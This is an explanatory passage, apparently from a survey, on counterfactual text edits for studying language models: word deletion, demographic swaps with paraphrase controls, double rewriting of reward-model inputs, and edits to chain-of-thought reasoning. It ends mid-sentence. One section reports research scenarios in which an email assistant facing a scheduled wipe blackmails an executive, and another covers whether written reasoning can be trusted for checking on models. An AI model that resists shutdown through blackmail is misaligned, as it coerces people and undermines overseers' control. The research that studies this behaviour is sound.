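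The propensity score of "hot", given the rest of the sentence, is 0.9997, so almost no natural text contains the rest of the sentence without that word. Because of this overlap failure, ordinary text provides little evidence about how much the word matters to the classifier. Averaging gives it an importance of zero, which can be mistaken for evidence that the classifier ignores it.

Kim and colleagues reported that their method, which averages over BERT's suggested replacements for a word, beat simpler ones. Pham and colleagues traced that success to the test, which also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. When they scored the same methods by deleting words instead, averaging came last, so each test favored the method that made the same kind of edit.

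Realistic replacements may help more when many words are removed at once. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting one word lowered classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. LIME, a popular method that scores words by testing many copies of a text with random words deleted, removes about half the words on average, and this lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Replacing the words LIME deletes with BERT's top predictions gave slightly but consistently better results in retraining tests, but the highlighted words did not match human annotators' highlights any better.

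### Current models

Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, most current language models learn to predict the next token and are never trained on a token that stands for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens and so learn to read a mask as "no information". Even so, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and assumes that this creates no out-of-distribution artifacts.

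The evidence is mixed on whether the way words are removed changes the results. Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2, an early next-token model, by keeping the highlighted words and removing the others. They counted how often the highlighted words preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. This happened 59.8% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 12.9% of the time when they were replaced with a filler token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) swapped zero vectors for padding tokens, and its method ranked the same against the baselines on Llama and Qwen models. However, neither filler represents a missing word in those models, so the agreement between the two sets of results is limited reassurance.

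In their main experiment, Basu and Chakraborty compared two edits, deleting words and replacing them with words from other examples, using seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, the highlights won 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were almost equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. With long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure. The replacement texts are hardly natural either (one is "gorgeous a seductive an"), so a disagreement between the two edits shows that the result depends on the edit, but not which edit to trust.

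The random sets are the most useful part of this design. Removing a large share of a text's words damages it whichever words are removed, and comparing the highlights with the same number of random words accounts for some of that damage. In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the highlights did worse than random words.

A fair comparison also has to hold the amount of removed text constant. Some newer metrics keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can look better merely because its importance scores are higher on average, so more of the text is kept. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

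Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a more specific distortion, in which missing words push a model toward certain answers. They replaced words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS", gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured

missingness bias = D_KL(answer shares on ablated texts ‖ answer shares on full texts)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Fine-tuning on ablated inputs, which worked so well for BERT, still left a bias of 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on another. On brain scans, it reduced an image model's bias to 0.0007. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and fit a simple linear correction to its output scores, which often did as well as retraining or better. But their measure doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar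 inputs from the effect of lost information. A perfect model that sees almost none of a question should choose the most common answer, and that would count as bias.

Deleting much of a prompt can also have little effect on larger models. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) deleted programming prompts piece by piece, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 2 to 4 points after the third and fourth deletions. Even when the prompt didn't include the problem's identifying name, accuracy collapsed only after at least 80% of the words had been deleted. The models may have recognized well-known problems from fragments, so a small drop doesn't prove that the deleted words wouldn't matter in a new problem.

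*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models did not reliably identify what was missing from a document and did better when a placeholder marked each omission. Silently deleting a sentence is therefore a different edit from replacing it with "<missing line>", even though both remove the same words.

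## Rewrites that change more than the target attribute

A good rewriting model can turn a clinical vignette about a man into one about a woman without the obvious gaps that deleting words leaves. The new vignette can read like any other clinical note and probably lies well within the training support. The effect estimate can still be wrong, because the rewrite may change other details along with the patient's gender.

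### Every wording brings something along

A text can indicate "female" in several ways, so Yang and colleagues argue that every counterfactual edit is a compound treatment, causal inference's term for a treatment that bundles several changes. Even a one-word swap changes word frequencies and associations along with the patient's sex.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for healthcare, salary or legal advice, and signaled the user's race in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with a user from that group, or a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English. For each cue, they recorded how much the answers differed from those given to the same requests without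 a cue.

The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue stayed the same, while shifts for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 when the type of cue changed. Part of the first correlation probably comes from the wording around the cue. A name, for example, appears in an extra line before the request, and that line is identical for both groups apart from the name.

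The choice of cue also changed the conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time.

Reading difficulty was one of the bundled features, and it predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The clearest case is OLMo2, a model that never inferred "Black" from the dialect when Tonneau and colleagues asked it to guess the user's race. Yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. It apparently responded to the form of the language without identifying the group. The gap is still real for people who write that way, but this result doesn't justify expecting the same gap when a user's name is the only cue.

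More realistic cues tend to convey more unintended information. An explicit label is artificial, since few people state their race before asking about a salary, but it conveys relatively little besides race. A first name is more natural, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that names also suggest social class, which their name-only audit could not separate from race.

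The effect of a swap also depends on the words around it. In an example from *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a sentiment classifier gives "a deep and meaningful film" the same label when "movie" replaces "film", but the same swap flips the label of a similar sentence that ends in "moving film". They found such a neighboring sentence for about 96% of test reviews by changing 1.3 words on average, even for classifiers trained to resist synonym swaps. They therefore measure demographic bias by averaging the effect of a swap over many natural sentences close to the original. This makes the result depend less on one sentence, but every sentence in the average still uses the same pair of words.

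### The rewriting model's own style

A script that replaces "he" with "she" leaves most of the prose alone. A language model often doesn't, whatever its instructions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares human and model edits of the same human-written essays. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), the models' edits moved the essays in the same direction whichever model made them, and into a region of embedding space that no earlier human essay occupied. (An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.)

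Human editing may not remove the style a model adds when it rewrites a text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts towards their own style, but the results still resembled model text more than they resembled the same people's unaided writing. A clinician who edits a rewritten vignette may likewise leave much of the model's style in place.

Suppose an auditor has 100 notes about men, all written by clinicians, and has a model rewrite each one to be about a woman. The male versions then differ from the female versions in style as well as sex, because clinicians wrote the former and the model wrote the latter. If style counts as part of the rest of the text, the propensity score is close to 0 for one style and close to 1 for the other. Overlap therefore fails in the audit data, even if the hospital sees equal numbers of men and women with the same complaints.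 The average difference in output combines the effect of sex with the effect of having a model rewrite the note.

A polished rewrite may be more familiar to a model than a clinician's abbreviated note, because developers train models partly on model-written text. Consistent with this, *The MedPerturb Dataset* reports that medical students changed their treatment decisions more than models did when GPT-4 turned clinical vignettes into simulated conversations and then into summaries. The paper suggests that models may read model-written text better than people do, but also that the conversion may have dropped or obscured clinical details.

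### A paraphrase as a placebo

If any rewording can change a model's answer, the natural control is a rewording that leaves the target attribute alone. Yang and colleagues tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's sex matters clinically. They swapped all the gendered words in each vignette and, separately, had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of the original, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap did.

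| Model | Flip rate after the sex swap | Flip rate after the paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The smaller model was almost as likely to change its answer when one sentence was reworded as when the sex was swapped, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of a serious sex effect. The larger model responded more to the swap than to the paraphrase, by 1.4 percentage points.

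A flip rate misses any change that doesn't cross the line between two answers, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the full answer probabilities. Let P be the model's probabilities for the original text, Q those for an edited text, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

d(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M)

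It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two versions share no possible answer. If xᵢ is an original vignette, xᵢ′ its sex-swapped version and xᵢ″ its paraphrase, the quantity to test is

Δᵢ = d(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′)) − d(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ″))

A one-sided paired t-test asks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero:

t = mean(Δ) / (s / √N)

where s is the standard deviation of the Δᵢ and N the number of vignettes. Some vignettes are close calls that almost any edit would tip, and the pairing compares each of them with itself.

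The control paraphrase also has to change about the same share of tokens as the target edit. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of triage vignettes, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. At 60% of the tokens, it changed 14%. The effect of a one-word sex swap would therefore look too small if the control were a heavy paraphrase, and a light paraphrase would make the effect of a heavy rewrite look too large. For each vignette, Yang and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts to produce a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target edit's.

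Matching a paraphrase to an edit by the number of tokens changed works for small edits. One patient's question about arm pain has 58 tokens, and swapping the patient's sex changes one of them. The matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". For large edits, the matching often fails. Rewriting the same message to be more expressive changed 222 tokens, while the closest acceptable paraphrase changed 142. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too few tokens.

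### MedPerturb with a control

*The MedPerturb Dataset* originally reported that edits to gender and style affect models more than they affect people. Its evidence was that decisions on the original vignettes predicted decisions on the edited versions better for medical students than for models. But it had no paraphrase control, and it acknowledges in its limitations section that the style edits may reflect artifacts of the model that wrote them.

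Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis for two Llama 3.1 models with length-matched paraphrases as the control. They tested four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colorful language) on three triage questions with five measures of change. Of the 120 tests across both models, five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five were for colorful language in the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect in either model. Colorful language changed the smaller model's answers about self-management 17 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. This difference may be too high, because many of the paraphrases changed the text less than the edits they were matched to.

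Rerunning the identical prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Fourteen of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model moved the answers more than repeated sampling did, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase control. For example, the gender swap on the larger model exceeded repeated sampling on two of the three questions. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the drop from 14 to 2 can't be attributed entirely to the paraphrases. Still, an auditor who allows only for random sampling can easily mistake a general sensitivity to wording for a demographic effect.

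A test this strict might fail to detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues also tried it where an effect was certain. They swapped the gendered words and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed 87% of its answers, far more than after a paraphrase. This result shows only that the test can detect a very large effect.

Their experiment with occupations is more informative. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and recorded the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". They then swapped the gender of each biography and fitted

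(log-odds after the swap) − (log-odds after the control edit) = β × direction + error

where direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so a swap to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The effect was overwhelmingly significant, yet for the larger model the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. Most biographies were nowhere near the borderline, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

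### What the control cannot settle

The regression found what the flip rate nearly missed because it keeps the direction of each change. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out exactly how much a flip rate hides. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability p₀ for the male version of a vignette and p₁ for the female version, and we sample one answer to each. The chance that the two answers differ is

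p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½ [2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

Half the term in square brackets is the average rate at which the model gives different answers to the same input. A real effect adds only the square of its size to the flip rate, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds 1 point.

Comparing flip rates can even hide the effect completely. Suppose the model recommends admission with probability p₀ = 0.5 for the male version and p₁ = 0.6 for the female version. Two runs of the male version then disagree 50% of the time, and so do a male run and a female run. The direction of the flips still reveals the effect. In 1,000 such vignettes, we would expect about 300 flips towards admission for the woman and 200 the other way. If there were no effect, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times.

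For this reason Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a signed paired test, such as McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of flip. But if the model favors women in half the cases and men in the other half, the flips can cancel and the test can miss both effects.

Similar arithmetic applies when the control is a paraphrase, and it weakens one of the null results from Yang and colleagues. They reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. In Llama 3.1 70B, changing the person from White to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios, but the answers did not change significantly more than after a paraphrase. The tests compared only the size of the changes and ignored their direction. If paraphrases moved the log-odds by 2 in random directions and changing race always raised them by 1, these tests would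 miss the effect of race every time, even though it was consistent.

Evidence for no effect requires limits on how large the effect could be. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared pain assessments for patients who differed only in stated or implied race and sex. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They also showed that any difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid prescriptions, so they report "no detected difference" rather than no difference.

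Planting a known effect is another way to find out what a test would miss. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic effect in 36 comparisons, then added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. They estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero.

A paraphrase may also differ from the target edit in familiarity. The paraphrasing model can choose natural wording, but a sex swap must keep the rest of the vignette, even if the resulting combination is unusual. Suppose a paraphrase flips 6% of answers and changing "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male" flips 10%. The extra 4 points could reflect the patient's sex or the unusual pairing of name and sex, and matching the number of changed tokens doesn't separate the two. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded clinical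 note can also shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. The paraphrase then has a real effect of its own, and using it as the control can understate the effect of the target edit.

A better placebo would be about as odd as the target edit but irrelevant to the decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues include two such controls in the design of their auditing software, one with a sham attribute and one with a rare token. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a simple version, in which "White", "Black" or "standing" is inserted at the same position in a sentence. Across five models, "Black" changed the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by 0.102, "White" by 0.025 and "standing" by −0.008. An extra word alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of "Black". However, one placebo word can't match both racial terms in how often they occur in that position, so this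 test checks the effect of adding a word more than the effect of the word's familiarity.

### Rewriting twice

The paraphrase control estimates how much a model reacts to rewording, but it leaves the original and the rewrite in different styles. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, change the comparison itself. They study reward models, and their procedure has three steps:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-4o in their experiments) to rewrite a response so that the target attribute changes and nothing else does.
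2. Ask it to rewrite the result back to the original value of the attribute.
3. Compare the rewards of the two rewrites, and leave the original out.

Any habit of the rewriting model, such as correcting spelling, should then affect both texts. Let R(y) be the reward for response y, and let Re₁(y) and Re₀(y) be rewrites that give y the attribute or take it away. The estimated effect for one response is

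δᵢ = R(Re₁(Re₀(yᵢ))) − R(Re₀(yᵢ)) if the original has the attribute

δᵢ = R(Re₁(yᵢ)) − R(Re₀(Re₁(yᵢ))) if it does not

The average of the first kind estimates the effect on the treated, and the average of the second kind estimates the effect on the untreated. Weighting the two by their shares of the data gives the average treatment effect.

To prove that this works, Reber and colleagues need two assumptions. Divide each response into the target attribute Z, features T that the rewriting model never alters, such as the topic, and features U that it may alter, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the U of a rewritten text follows the same distribution whichever direction the rewrite goes. The second is that the altered features add to the reward without interacting with anything else:

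R = A(Z, T) + B(U)

Comparing an original that has the attribute with its single rewrite then gives, on average,

A(1, T) − A(0, T) + B(original U) − E[B(rewritten U)]

The first two terms are the effect we want, and the last two are the bias from comparing unpolished text with polished text. With two rewrites, both texts have a rewritten U, so the bias becomes E[B(rewritten U)] − E[B(rewritten U)] = 0.

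Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should have no effect on the reward, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the IMDB film reviews that did. One of these reviews, which mentions "oJhn Ritter" and "Audrye Hepburn", had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the spelling without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again but did not restore the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6.

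The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes an initial vowel look harmful. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole dataset, both the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews became more negative as the researchers added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be about zero. They changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The plain comparison's estimate grew as length and sentiment became more correlated. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

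### What happens to length bias

Reber and colleagues found that, for several leading reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect in a plain comparison of long and short responses than with double rewriting. They suggest that the bias toward long responses that many researchers attribute to reward models may be mainly an artifact of the plain comparison. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. Measured by double rewriting, that preference fell less than it had seemed to, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

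One of their published samples shows how this happens. A short answer about solid-state drives ran its points together with dashes and earned a reward of 0.134. A longer rewrite put the points in a tidy list and earned 0.174. Shortening that rewrite kept the list and earned 0.163. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated length effect of 0.040, but comparing the two versions that use the list gives only 0.010.

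The smaller figure is closer to the effect of length alone. Someone who plans to train a language model against this reward model should still be careful with it, because the model in training can make its responses longer and add tidy lists at the same time.

### The price of a common style

Double rewriting repairs the overlap failure in style. Texts with and without the target attribute have both passed through the rewriting model, so style no longer distinguishes them. But this changes the estimand to the effect of the attribute on rewritten text, and applying the result to the original texts relies entirely on the additivity assumption.

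Suppose a reward model gives 1 extra point for politeness in clean prose but only 0.2 points in prose full of typos, because the typos dominate its score. If all the original responses are full of typos and GPT-4o cleans them up, double rewriting estimates the effect as 1 point, although the effect on the originals is 0.2. Similarly, auditors using triage notes could accurately measure how a model treats women described in GPT-4o's prose but learn little about how it treats women described in hurried clinical shorthand.

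Rewriting can also make texts strange. One response in the data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size, a question with no clear sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, it asked about folding them to be "annoyingly the same size".

The two texts also differ in that one has gone through the rewriting model once and the other twice. If a second pass adds c points of polish, the estimated effect on the treated is too high by c and the effect on the untreated is too low by c. The errors cancel in the average treatment effect if half of the originals have the attribute, but each group's estimate remains biased. Reber and colleagues found that the two groups' estimates can differ substantially, and that difference may be partly real and partly due to the extra pass.

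### Errors that depend on direction

The greater danger is that the rewriting model makes different mistakes in each direction. In another published sample, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. When asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o changed this to what the degree is "unable to" do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The rewrite back to positive sentiment restored the meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.070, but it includes the effect of reversing a factual statement. The second rewrite can't cancel this error because it occurs only when the sentiment is changed to negative.

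If we drop the first assumption and keep the second, the expected estimate is

true effect + E[B(U) after a rewrite towards 1] − E[B(U) after a rewrite towards 0]

An invented example shows how large the extra terms can get. A reward model gives 1 point for a long response and 3 points for headings. None of the original responses has headings, and half are long. The rewriting model adds headings when asked to lengthen a response and removes them when asked to shorten one.

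| Original | Reward of original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The true effect of length is 1. The single-rewrite estimate averages 2.5 and the double-rewrite estimate is 4, so the second rewrite makes the error worse.

A researcher can't detect this bias from the rewards alone. Suppose that length added 4 points, that typos in the long originals lowered their rewards by 3 points, and that the rewriting model corrected typos both when lengthening and when shortening texts. Every reward in the table would be the same, but the double-rewrite estimate of 4 would be correct. To tell the two situations apart, the researcher has to look at the texts, for instance by counting headings and typos in the long and short rewrites. A classifier trained to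 detect edited text could help find differences that nobody thought to count.

In a bias audit, the rewriting model may have the same bias the audit is trying to measure. If it tends to describe patients as anxious when it makes them female and as stoic when it makes them male, rewrites in both directions add its stereotypes to the comparison. The auditor could then find a sex effect in a triage model that responds to anxiety but not to sex.

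## Edits to a model's own written reasoning

Researchers also edit text the model wrote itself, especially its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Anyone who reads this text to check on a model needs to know whether the answer depends on it. To test this, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) keeps the reasoning before a given step, replaces that step with a mistaken version, lets the model continue from there, and counts how often the final answer changes.

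Suppose a model is working out the cost of three boxes at $4 each and writes "3 × 4 = 12". We change the 12 to 15 and let the model continue. It may use the 15 in its answer, point out the mistake and fix it, or go on using 12 without comment. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call these outcomes error propagation, self-correction and silent bypass.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) treats the same test as an estimate of an average treatment effect. It adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and calls the step "decorative" if the model's answer hardly depends on it. That label assumes the model would respond to its own mistake the same way as to one a researcher typed in.

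### On-policy and off-policy text

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning before it, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences are usually off-policy, as are sentences that the same model wrote in a different context.

With an open model, anyone can calculate how likely the model was to write an inserted sentence. If q is the question, c the reasoning so far, and w₁ to wₘ the tokens of sentence s, then

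p(s | q, c) = p(w₁ | q, c) × p(w₂ | q, c, w₁) × … × p(wₘ | q, c, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

A single run of the model gives every factor. The pretraining distribution seldom allows outsiders such a calculation.

A low probability doesn't prove that a sentence is off-policy, since a model can express the same idea in many ways. If it would express doubt 20% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, each wording has a probability of only 0.0002. It is more useful to continue the reasoning from the same point 100 times and count how many of the next sentences express doubt. That share estimates the propensity score:

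e(X) = Pr(next sentence expresses doubt | q, c)

In an archive of clinical notes, a researcher has to estimate this score from notes that resemble one another. In written reasoning, the model assigns the treatment, and the researcher can repeat the assignment from the same starting point. If none of the 100 sentences expresses doubt, overlap has failed in the sample, though not necessarily in the model.

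### Blackmail and whistleblowing

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in scenarios where a model has to decide what to do. In the first, the model is an email assistant called Alex at an invented consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some chains of thought lead to blackmail. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

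Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model: expressions of doubt, ethical concerns, possible consequences, alternative options, pauses, and questions about the current approach. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models, and the same model in other contexts. For the on-policy edits, they sampled possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning, which they judged by embedding similarity.

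All three kinds of foreign sentence had effects close to zero on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, up to a 100% reduction for some targets. The insertions went into the five positions in each chain where resampling had shown the largest influence. This choice could have favored the resampled sentences, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

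Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, mentioned it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the middle category and includes a separate test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
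|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones. However, the middle category accounted for most of the difference, and the model changed its plan at nearly the same rate for both kinds of sentence. These local results don't explain why resampled sentences affected the final decision so much more.

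Part of the answer may be that a plan can change in any direction. In one published sample, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to consider telling Kyle's superiors about his behavior. That counts as a change of plan, but Alex would still be using the secret against Kyle. A later sentence can also undo a change that the 128-character window records.

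The third row of the table suggests that fit with the preceding reasoning matters more than style. Sentences from the same model have its usual style, but in the blackmail scenario the model ignored them as often as it ignored sentences from elsewhere.

The order reverses in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least and resampled ones most. Macar and colleagues suggest this may be because corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Their two local measures also disagree there. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how much the text changed after the insertion, resampled sentences scored highest, at 3.84, and handwritten ones lowest, at 3.49. The blackmail scenario therefore doesn't show that foreign text always has the weaker effect.

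### How a model handles text that does not fit

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the small effects to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites off-policy text. If they are right, inserting a handwritten expression of doubt gives an estimate biased towards zero for the effect of doubt that arises in the model's own reasoning.

There is good evidence that models correct foreign text in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations of each edited chain. In most conditions, most continuations were still correct for nearly every problem. When a Wikipedia passage replaced a step about a two-digit number,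 one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the problem.

About 15% of the sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. The share rose immediately after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt also seems to help the model recover from an edit. When the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought early in a logic problem and then added the word "Wait", the share of problems with mostly correct answers rose by 20.5 percentage points.

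Inserting the Wikipedia passages more than tripled the average length of the reasoning, not counting the inserted text. A test that checks only the final answer would not detect this increase.

A sentence can be out of place even if the model wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took the first few words of Llama-3.1-70B's answer to a request to describe haggis, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after a request to think of any food. The model's predictions for the following tokens were less certain than after the haggis request, and the same happened with seven other topics. The vaguer request probably doesn't fully explain this, because the version without post-training showed the reverse.

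Foreign text doesn't always push an estimate towards zero. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing a model's reasoning so far was meant to be harmless, but it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrases had lost many of the original's hedges, and the models continued in the same assertive style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote less than before, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. A paraphrase is a useful baseline for an edited vignette, but in these experiments it had a substantial effect of its own.

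A model may also detect that someone inserted text into its earlier responses and then behave differently, which could distort the measurement. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether text in its earlier responses was its own. The model identified 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its usual preferences, with no false positives. Models rarely mentioned insertions unprompted, and they often returned to their usual answer without identifying the insertion. According to *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models detect changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they probably respond to general oddities in the text.

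### When the model follows the mistake

A small effect can also mean that the model didn't need the step. Jia and Mu inserted mistakes into reasoning by Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on questions it had answered correctly. When they changed a number or an operation in grade-school mathematics problems, the model followed the mistake only 3.9% of the time. The same kind of edit in a harder set of arithmetic problems misled it 64.5% of the time. The inserted mistakes were unfamiliar text in both sets, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the low figure. The model could probably solve the grade-school problems without relying on the altered step.

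The size of the mistake mattered little. Adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as doubling it and adding 3, and the rates differed by at most 4 percentage points within either set of problems. If larger mistakes are also less plausible to the model, this is further evidence that plausibility was not the main influence.

Across broader collections of questions, the model followed the mistake in 22.3% of cases on a general knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The second figure is probably too high. Two people labeled a random sample from the hard tasks and found that the model followed the mistake in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Some answers originally marked wrong were right but in an unexpected format.

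Ignoring a mistake and correcting it are even harder to tell apart. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that did not follow the mistake, using four versions of the instructions. The share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the versions. Claims about how a model avoids a planted mistake therefore need more caution than claims about how often it does so.

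*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives a related explanation for small effects. It compares several edits to single steps, including deletion, replacement with filler and paraphrase, and finds highly correlated outcomes. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from other steps. If unfamiliar text were the main cause, filler should have produced quite different outcomes from a fluent paraphrase.

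A text edit can have a larger effect than a direct change to the model's internal state. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of lookups between invented names, so that each answer depended on the name found in the step before. In one test, they replaced a name in the written reasoning, which produced the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the model's activations (its internal numerical values) at that name with activations from a run that had reached a different name. This produced the predicted new answer 76.9% of the time.

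Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the original step mattered, because a model can reread the altered name and work from it. But some of the gap may come from the activation edit. Even when they replaced the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which should have changed every answer, only 83% changed as predicted. That rate was supposed to be an upper limit, but the text edit exceeded it, so the activation results are an imperfect standard for judging the text edit.

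### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove the idea it expresses. If we remove "Kyle is having an affair, which gives me leverage" from the blackmail reasoning, the model may write much the same thing two sentences later. The final decision then stays the same even if the idea was essential to it.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, meaning the number of times they have to resample before its content stays away. They resample from the sentence onwards and look for the closest match to it in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. They then calculate the importance of sentence Sᵢ in two ways. Let A be the final outcome with the sentence in place, A′ the outcome after resampling, and Tⱼ the new sentence at position j. With ≉ for "differs in meaning from",

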